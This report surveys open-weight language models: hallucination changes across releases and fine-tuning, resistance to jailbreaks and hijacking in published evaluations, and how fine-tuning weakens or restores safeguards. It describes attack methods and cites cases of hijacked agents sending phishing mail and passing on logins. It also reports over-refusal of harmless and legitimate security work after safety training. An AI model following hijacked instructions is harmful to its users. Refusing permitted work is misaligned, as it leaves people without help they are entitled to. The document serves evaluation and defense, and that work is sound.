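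Further training by a model's own developer can also increase hallucination. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base model behind V3 to reason, and Vectara soon found that R1 hallucinated more than V3. On the August list, R1's rate is 14.3% and V3's is 3.9%. R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, so longer summaries can't be the cause. Outsiders who train an open-weight model to reason may also make it hallucinate more, especially if they reward it only for solving mathematics and coding problems.

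### What a model knows

Fine-tuning has a smaller effect on questions that a model has to answer from memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, got 19.4% right in the March 2026 results from Artificial Analysis. Nvidia's fine-tuned version got 16.5%. Hermes 4 70B, which Nous Research built on the same Llama model about a year later, got 18.2% when it answered directly and 23.3% when it reasoned first. Hermes probably gained little new knowledge, since it scored slightly lower than Llama when it answered directly. Reasoning seems to help a model recover facts it already has.

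With reasoning, Hermes scored within half a point of GPT-4o from August 2024, nearly closing the gap to a leading closed model from around the time its parent was released. But by March 2026, the best closed model scored 56%, and Kimi K2.5, a newer and much larger open-weight model, scored 34%. Someone who wanted more right answers would have done far better by switching to Kimi than by adopting Hermes.

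This fits the evidence, cited earlier by Casper and colleagues, that models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training. Similarly, when Ant's team trained Qwen3-14B on facts from insurance textbooks and regulations, the model's score on insurance theory rose only from 77.8% to 80.9%. Training it to work through actuarial problems step by step raised its score on one actuarial test from 47% to 71%.

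### What the next release changes

Moonshot's Kimi models show how much a developer can lower the hallucination rate between releases. In Artificial Analysis' test, K2.5 answered 34% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 65%. K2.6, released about three months later, answered 33% correctly and had a rate of 39%. Wrong answers fell from about 42 to about 27 per 100 questions, almost entirely because K2.6 abstained more often.

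K3 then seemed to undo part of this. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its hallucination rate of 51% as a regression. But K3 also got 46% of questions right, which left fewer to get wrong. Wrong answers rose only from about 27 to 28 per 100 questions, while right answers rose by 13. Anyone who tracks only the hallucination rate would therefore record K3 as a step backwards, even though it gives users about as many false answers as before and many more true ones.

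How much a new release reduces hallucination in summaries depends on the model's size. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 seven months later. In Vectara's August 2025 results, the hallucination rate fell from 25.2% to 3.7% for the smallest version and from 15.8% to 4.4% for the next smallest, but only from 3.0% to 2.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Ant's fine-tuning lowered that 2.8% to 0.6% in a few months. This was a larger improvement than Alibaba's new generation made at that size, at least on a test Ant had trained for.

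New releases can also hallucinate more. DeepSeek's original V3 had a hallucination rate of 3.9%, the March 2025 update had 8.0%, and V3.1, released that August, had 5.5%. A company that upgraded each time for better capability would have had more unsupported claims in its summaries after either upgrade than with the original, but it could have gone back to the original weights because it still had them.

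### Retrieval

A host can also reduce guessing without changing the weights by using retrieval, which means searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. The task then depends less on memory and is closer to Vectara's test, in which the model only has to stay faithful to the text. Even a small model that knows little can be very useful this way if the search finds the right documents.

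Retrieval still leaves many errors. In Ant's experiment, Qwen3-14B scored 74.8 for factuality when given the documents, and fine-tuning added 13.6 points on top of that. Separating the effect of retrieval from that of fine-tuning would require testing the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions with and without search, a comparison these results don't include.

Knowledge also affects how well a model searches. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without knowledge of the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and accurately summarise pages about the wrong topic.

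Closed models can use search too, so adding it to both doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Search helps open-weight models most when they mainly lack knowledge but are good at sticking to a text. DeepSeek V3.2 is an example. With reasoning on, it answered 33% of Artificial Analysis' questions correctly, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. But on Vectara's harder test, it was among the models closest to the lead, while Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25.

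## Do newer open-weight models resist jailbreaks and hijacking better?

Some do, but a later release date doesn't guarantee it. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In July 2026, it tried 31 public hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none worked. But in an outside test, nearly every jailbreak attempt worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is only two months older than GLM-5.2. The safeguards in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also did not stop either model from working on software exploits when the request was given as an agent task rather than an openly malicious question.

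### Open-weight models in 2025

The 12-to-1 figure comes from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

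R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models on both tests. DeepSeek released the newest, V3.1, three months later, in August 2025. NIST rates V3.1 as the most capable of the three, but it was easier to attack than R1-0528.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, without any filters DeepSeek might use on its own service. NIST's summary does not give the safeguard settings for the American models. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, so filters may account for part of their lead. But the American models also included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so the evaluation compared American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones.

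Differences among open-weight models can be just as large. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight of them, first with 1,024 single messages each and then with attacks spread over a conversation. The table lists the models by release date, with attack success rates rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Released | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
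| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 17% | 87% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 6% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 13% | 86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 6% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 18% | 80% |

The oldest model did worst, but gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek V3.1 came out in the same month, and multi-turn attacks worked twice as often on V3.1 as on gpt-oss-20b. Chang and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' priorities. Meta, for example, leaves much of the safety work to the people who build on its models, and Mistral acknowledges that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms. Gemma's good result may also be due to its size, since a model with only a billion parameters may be too weak to give attackers much of what they want.

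Chang and colleagues work for Cisco, which sells protection against these attacks. They used another language model to judge the answers, a method that counts some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures. They also tested each model as a black box, without knowing what guardrails, if any, were in place.

### GLM-5.2 and hijacking

CAISI published only capability and cost results when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. It reported V4's resistance to hijacking in July, as a comparison for GLM-5.2.

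In that test, an agent works in a simulated office full of made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attack in one of these and checks whether the agent carries out any part of the attacker's task. Four attacker tasks and three hiding places gave 12 combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI tried the 31 public attacks on practice scenarios, chose the most successful one and measured its success rate on new scenarios. This imitates an attacker who tests attacks beforehand. Using new scenarios also means that an attack's lucky successes in practice don't raise the final rate.

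Even the best attack never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model by testing one candidate after another. It ran the search five times and tracked the success rate of the best attack found so far as the number of candidates grew. GLM-5.2 resisted through more candidates than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This harder test covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

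CAISI tested the closed models, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, with their system-level safeguards on. It added no safeguards to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, because downloaded weights come without them. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines or pay for a closed model, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the weights rather than the safeguards.

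The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of age from that of developer. GLM-5.2 is about two months newer than V4 and K2.6, but it also comes from a different company, Z.ai. GLM-4.5-Air was already one of the harder models to jailbreak in the tests Cisco published in November 2025, so Z.ai may have been putting more work into security for some time. Running an older GLM model through the same attacks would help settle this.

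### Refusing questions and refusing work

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed, so an attacker would often have been better off without it.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks. In each one, the agent tries to build a working attack on a version of V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, that has a known flaw. The agent can send up to 300 messages, and CAISI counted how many it completed before a refusal or a block stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The closed models again had their publicly available safeguards switched on.

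Both results can be true because the openly malicious requests state their purpose and the exploit tasks don't. A professional tester and a criminal would describe the same flaw and ask for the same program, so the request gives a model no sign of bad intentions. The work is also split into small steps, such as reading code, compiling it and looking at an error message, and most of these are ordinary programming. A model could therefore refuse every request that mentions stealing passwords and still not refuse any of these steps.

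CAISI distinguishes coverage, which is how much harmful material a model refuses when asked directly, from robustness, which is how well those refusals hold up against a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 did fairly well on robustness but had no visible coverage of agentic exploit work. Its behaviour on the exploit tasks was not a jailbreak, since nobody had to bypass a refusal.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found the same lack of coverage. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either research or harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests on it. The Next Web doesn't say whether Claude's system-level safeguards were on, so those refusals may have come from the model, a filter or both.

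The biology results look harder to reconcile, because CAISI saw GLM-5.2 refuse some sensitive biological questions. It answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but it answered far more than the American models, and in more detail. SaferAI's tasks differed from CAISI's questions, and a model is probably less likely to refuse a request that could pass for laboratory work than one CAISI had picked out as sensitive.

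A model that refuses everything also refuses legitimate requests. A security team checking its own software needs a model that will build exploits, and Opus 4.7 would apparently have been little use to it. The Next Web notes that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its own. Anyone who measures safety by counting refusals should therefore also count how often the model refuses legitimate work.

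Kimi K3 did no better than GLM-5.2 on coverage. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it finished the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The American models in that assessment had their system-level safeguards off, so the results can't show whether K3 refuses less than a closed model in normal use. The institutes did not test K3 for jailbreaks or hijacking.

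### Jailbreaks of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3

A model can refuse every direct request for harmful help and still be easy to jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused all direct requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three jailbreaks, and each succeeded on at least 98% of requests in every domain. The jailbreaks took an attacker between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours. A jailbreak can impair a model so much that its answers are useless, but V4 Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

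Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, used DeepSeek's official service. Any system-level safeguards DeepSeek runs there were therefore in place but made no practical difference.

Somebody had published the 15-minute jailbreak on social media for V3.2, DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro with a 100% success rate. This is better evidence about progress than comparing the 94% for R1-0528 with the 98 to 100% for V4 Pro, because the attack stayed the same while the model changed, whereas those two figures come from different requests and different attacks.

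Z.ai seems to have worked harder on the safety of its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. According to Baptista and Chen, the company says it added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights that users download.

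In late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. Anthropic chose the attacks and may well have trained its own models against the ones it knows best. Still, even the lowest success rate, 64%, is high for techniques that Anthropic calls simple.

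CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with public jailbreaks, while Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its own selection. The difference in results may therefore come from the attacks, and doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is easier to jailbreak. GLM-5.2's good result in July may also be partly due to CAISI using jailbreaks that work poorly on that model.

### Effort matters more than capability

Closed models can be easy to jailbreak too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI built a program that combines known jailbreaking techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding a universal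 jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

FAR.AI aimed to measure developers' safeguards as a whole, including filters and monitors as well as refusal training. It left out some attacks, and its prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

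The leaderboard has no open-weight models, so it can't be used to measure the gap between open and closed models. But the gap depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. An open-weight model that costs $100 to jailbreak would be far behind Fable and slightly ahead of Grok. The gap to Fable matters little to a customer choosing between Grok and an open-weight model.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk, Davies (2025) says that more capable models resist attacks only slightly better, even though they might be expected to understand better what an attacker is up to. Davies works on safeguards at AISI, which ran a competition with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked many models. He plotted each model's resistance against its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and R² was only 0.097.

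R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Here, capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Predicting each model's resistance from its GPQA score would reduce the typical error by only about 5% compared with guessing the average for every model, since √(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95.

Deliberate work by developers has made a much bigger difference. Davies's team jailbroke one model in about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew. A model released six months later took them more than seven hours. Davies, who doesn't name either model, attributes this kind of progress to investment in extra training and in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

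A model's resistance to jailbreaks can also vary with the type of request. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because its developer had concentrated on biology. Among the latest models from different companies, jailbreaking took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. His team has eventually jailbroken every model it has tested.

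Hijacking follows a similar pattern. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

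So open-weight models won't become hard to attack merely by catching up in capability. For example, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about equally well on most of CAISI's capability tests, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 more resistant to both hijacking and jailbreaks.

### Attackers who adapt

Capability tests use a fixed set of non-adversarial questions, but an attack success rate depends on what the attackers knew at the time of the test. CAISI therefore argues that hijacking tests have to change along with the attacks, since a model can learn to resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Chang and colleagues cite research by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences against such attacks. Attacks from a fixed list often had success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

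Persistence alone helps an attacker, even without learning. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Single-message attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average in Cisco's tests. If attempts were independent, someone at that rate would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 94% chance in 20. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. But an attacker who adapts each attempt to the last answer becomes more likely to succeed as he goes, which may partly explain why attacks over a conversation succeeded 64% of the time on average.

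Old attack-resistance scores also become too favourable over time. A model whose weights haven't changed will get about the same score on a mathematics test in December as it did in January, but its resistance to attack will probably have fallen because people will have published new attacks. Struppek and colleagues point out that copies of an open-weight model stay exposed, so a jailbreak that works today can be reused on them indefinitely.

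The organisers of the hijacking contest also tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. An attack that gets through the defences of a leading closed model may therefore also work on many open-weight models, even if no one has studied them, and the closed developer's fix won't protect those models.

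Testers should therefore try the attacks that worked on the closed models that were hardest to break. Withstanding attacks that have only beaten weak models is little evidence that a new open-weight model is robust.

### Why a lag in months doesn't work here

AISI put the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The available results allow only a rough estimate of the lag in robustness. By December 2025, some model had withstood attacks by Davies's team for more than seven hours. In May 2026, a 15-minute attack succeeded against V4 Pro. If the lag is measured from when a model first lasted seven hours, V4 Pro would have been at least five months behind, and the results don't indicate when it might catch up.

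We can conclude little from that figure because Davies was timing specialists who look for jailbreaks all day, while Struppek and colleagues were estimating the effort of an unskilled attacker. Davies also did not name the model that took seven hours, and the specialists may have spent some of that time getting past filters outside the weights. V4 Pro was probably not the most robust open-weight model of its time, and no comparable figure is available for GLM-5.2.

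The main difficulty, which better data would not remove, is that a lag in months assumes steady improvement. Robustness has instead jumped when a particular company decided to spend money on it, and other companies did not automatically follow. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 were both leading closed models in July 2026, but their prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard differed by a factor of at least 240, so it would make little sense to say how many months Grok was behind.

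FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, and that other companies can now copy methods already in use. A developer that decides to catch up might therefore need less time. But part of the protection comes from filters and monitors around the model, which an attacker running their own copy can leave out.

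## Does fine-tuning by others strengthen or weaken safeguards?

Fine-tuning by others has both strengthened and weakened safeguards. One of the small R1 models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 gave unsafe answers to nearly two thirds of the harmful requests on a standard test. By the end of April, outsiders had retrained it to give unsafe answers to only 1% of them. But most people who fine-tune a model are trying to improve something other than safety, such as its code or the accuracy of its tool calls, and their training often weakens refusals by accident.

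### Training a model to ignore hijackers

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to ignore instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Each training example pairs a genuine request with data that contains an unrelated instruction. The request might be for a recipe, and the data might be the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The training pushes the model towards the answer it would have given without the planted question, and away from an answer about yoga. The model writes both answers itself before training, so it learns which instructions to follow without learning someone else's style.

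| | Llama 3.3 70B | Defended version | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful hijackings, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| Successful hijackings, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% | 22.7% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed, WASP | 62.2% | 59.5% | 32.4% | 59.5% |

On InjecAgent, the original Llama was 31 points worse than GPT-4o, while the defended version matched GPT-5. The defended model first appeared in July 2025, about seven months after Llama 3.3. Chen and colleagues have since revised the study, so some of the figures are newer. The closed models' results also reflect any filters their developers run.

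Some of the researchers work at Meta, so the Llama result isn't purely the work of outsiders. The same training also cut successful hijackings of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%.

The defended Llama lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight tests of ability. An earlier version of the method stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% before. In the training examples, the planted instruction always came last, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which was often the user's. Chen and colleagues fixed this by moving about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data.

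These success rates are for attacks written in advance. In another test, the researchers let the attacker use the model's weights to search for the most effective wording, and 47.1% of attacks succeeded, down from 98.1% without the defence. Anyone who downloads the defended model can run that kind of search. The defence also relies on the host's software to mark outside text as data. If the host pastes a web page straight into the user's message, the model cannot distinguish the page's instructions from the user's.

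### Safer versions of R1

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's reasoning. The largest was made from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to compare the two models' answers in 350 cases. GPT-4o judged Llama's answer safer in 45.7% of cases and the answer from DeepSeek's version safer in 32.3%, so DeepSeek's reasoning training probably undid some of Meta's safety training.

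Jiang and colleagues then trained two of the smaller models to be safer. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) each did the same for five model sizes. The next table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The tests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
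| Time since R1's release | under 6 weeks | 10 to 14 weeks | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Training examples | 40,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety measure | safe answers | compliance under a jailbreak, 0 to 1 (lower is safer) | safe answers, average of four tests |
| Safety, before and after | 46.6% to 62.3% | 0.71 to 0.25 | 55.7% to 94.6% |
| Ability, before and after | 40.4% to 40.5% (coding) | 54.1 to 55.1 (five tests) | 56.3 to 55.2 (five tests) |

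All three groups trained the models on examples that include reasoning before the refusal. Jiang and colleagues also tried plain safe answers from GPT-3.5, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 36.4% to 95.2%. But the model's score on a coding test fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, probably because the short answers taught it to stop reasoning. Training on reasoned answers preserved its coding score but raised its share of safe answers to only 53.4%.

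Wang and colleagues got more safety from fewer examples by choosing them carefully. They collected 41,000 harmful requests, had R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy, and had GPT-4o grade the results. They then picked 1,000 examples that got full marks and covered a good range of harms. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on these took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. *R1-ACT* (2025), a later method, took 90 minutes on one. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop people from doing this kind of safety training.

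On these tests, the retrained models scored higher than at least one leading closed model. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 dated the day after R1's release. It gave safe answers to 89.5% of direct harmful requests and 53.2% of a set of jailbreaks. The 7-billion-parameter R1 scored 36.4% and 49.6%, and its STAR-1 version scored 99.0% and 87.6%. These figures come from two papers, but both measured the original R1 model and got nearly the same results for it. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's reasoning models, which may have been safer than Gemini. Both sets of requests were fixed in advance, so no attacker could adapt them to the retrained models.

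The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. The share that the 8-billion-parameter model fully answered fell from 90.8% before the training to 56.8% afterwards. It fell from 94.0% to 79.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 90.0% to 9.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as slight, which is hard to accept for the 7-billion-parameter model.

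Wang and colleagues had the same problem and partly fixed it by adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Across two models, the share of harmless questions answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

A host can also make R1 safer without training, by making it skip its reasoning. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers to 99.7%. But people choose R1 because it reasons, so few would want this setting for everything.

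There appear to be no published download figures for these protective derivatives, so it is unclear how many users switched to them from the original models.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. Llama 2 originally gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the test requests. After a single pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, it did so for 16.1%. The same training raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service.

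One reason is that nearly every example in such a collection ends with a helpful answer, so the model practices answering but not refusing. Lin and colleagues had the same problem when nearly all their training examples ended in a tool call. Refusal training also seems to affect mainly the first few words of a reply, so a model that has learned to begin every reply helpfully may continue that way.

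Adding refusals to the training data reduces harmful answers, but only up to a point. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca gave harmful answers 31.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% when 250 refusals were mixed in and 22.1% with 1,000. The developer of a closed model can add such examples to every customer's training data, while the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend that users add them.

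*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) studied the cheaper fine-tuning methods that most people now use, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones. The researchers trained 235 versions of four models on ordinary conversations and another 96 on code. Results depended heavily on the original model. Llama's safety was fairly stable, Qwen's improved slightly, Gemma's fell the most and Mistral's varied the most. Llama's developer had put it through two rounds of safety training, while Mistral's documentation mentions none. Training on code did about as much harm as training on conversations.

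Safety also depended on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the model, was generally safer than methods that learn a string of numbers to put in front of each input. Taraghi and colleagues found that LoRA was also by far the most common method, used in about 96% of the roughly 50,000 published models whose settings they could read.

### What happened to published derivatives

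The models in those experiments were made for research. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested derivatives that other people had published, and compared each with its parent on 15 sets of questions. Eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B averaged 50.9 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, 4.9 points lower than the parent.

That average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. One of the eight is the raw model from before Meta's safety training, not a derivative of the safety-trained parent, and it scored 17.5 points lower than the parent. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. Another was a deliberately unsafe version, though it lost only 1.9 points. One derivative was 6.2 points safer than the parent.

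Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B had a different problem. They refused harmful requests about as well as their parent did, but refused many more harmless ones, and their score for answering harmless requests fell from 46.4 to 26.3. The effect can vary a lot even when people train for the same purpose, as it did for the three derivatives labelled for function calling (also called tool calling). The figures are changes in points from the parent's score.

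| Derivative | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-FC (Llama 3.2 1B) | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama 3.2 1B) | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

If a company adopted the Qwen derivative for its tool calls, its users would notice that the model often refused to help them, but the company might see the safety score rise and think the model had improved.

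Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models with a wide range of purposes, so these averages may not hold for public derivatives in general. The models are also very small. The Llama parent scored only 16.9 for knowledge and reasoning, which leaves little room to measure a decline.

### Repairing a derivative afterwards

Han and Takahashi also built a patch that restores some of the lost safety without more training. They compare the parent's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones, and use the difference to make a small adjustment to the derivative's weights. The adjustment takes a minute or two to calculate for a small model, and the same one can serve every derivative of that parent. They measure the result as the share of the loss that the patch restores:

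100 × (patched − derivative) / (parent − derivative)

The patch raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.5 points in the derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B, which had lost 4.9 points. It therefore restored 173% of the loss and left the models safer than their parent. The next table averages four scores: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and knowledge and reasoning.

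| Parent | Parent's score | Derivatives | After the patch | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.4 | 50.8 | 50.5 | −11% |

The patch was less effective on larger models. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the score for refusing harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 7.6, so the models were slightly worse overall. Even among the small Llama models, three of the eight had a lower average after the patch.

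These figures are rough. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn the safety gain for the small models into a loss. The researchers also built and tested the patch on different questions from the same 15 sets, and they didn't test it against attackers who adapt. The patch looks useful for a company that has to use a small derivative and can't retrain it, provided the company checks how many harmless requests the patched model refuses.

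### Safeguards built to survive retraining

Some people remove safeguards on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models altered this way and published between January 2024 and March 2026. Others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful retraining too much trouble.

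The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data so the model never learns it. Fine-tuning is poor at adding knowledge, so it is harder to restore a missing subject than a missing refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this approach with material relevant to biological weapons. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and made the safeguard more durable. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it removed many harmless documents.

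Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering training data proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they suggest that the details of the filter matter a good deal. Removing a whole field of science seems to have a lasting effect, while removing toxic text or a narrow topic does not. It's unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, since defending software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it. A model that has never learned a subject could presumably still use a document about it that a user supplies.

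No safeguard has yet held up across the leading open-weight models. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers from Waterloo, FAR.AI and elsewhere tested 21 of them in 2026 and could modify every one to get past its protections. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said current defences don't seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe once someone modifies it. This result doesn't show whether some models were much harder to modify than others, and making modification harder is the most that a durable safeguard could achieve.

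### Which copies people run

Downloads of open-weight models are concentrated in a few families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models, which had been downloaded 2.04 billion times by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these downloads and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to retrain. Of the new derivatives published in February 2026, 69% were built on Qwen models. A good set of safety examples for a handful of small Qwen models could therefore reach a large part of the market, if fine-tuners used it.

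Old models stay popular for a long time. People downloaded Llama models another 152 million times in the six months to March 2026, although Meta had released few new ones over the previous year. Customers of hosting services seem to move on faster. On OpenRouter, Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of open-model use in January 2025, but a year later none were among the ten most-used open models. Lambert and Brand warn that downloads are an imperfect measure of use. An automated system may download the same file every day, while a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it.

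Many people don't get their copy of an open-weight model from its original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion model downloads from Hugging Face, including image models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Qwen with 4.6%. Individual users and online communities together had 57.6%. This is only a rough estimate of the share that goes to derivatives and repackaged copies, because some of these publishers also train their own models.

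Repackaging puts another step between a fix and the user. If a developer corrects a model's chat template or publishes safer weights, someone has to make a new compressed version, and everyone who has the old one has to replace it. Hosts can't force the change on copies that run on other people's machines.

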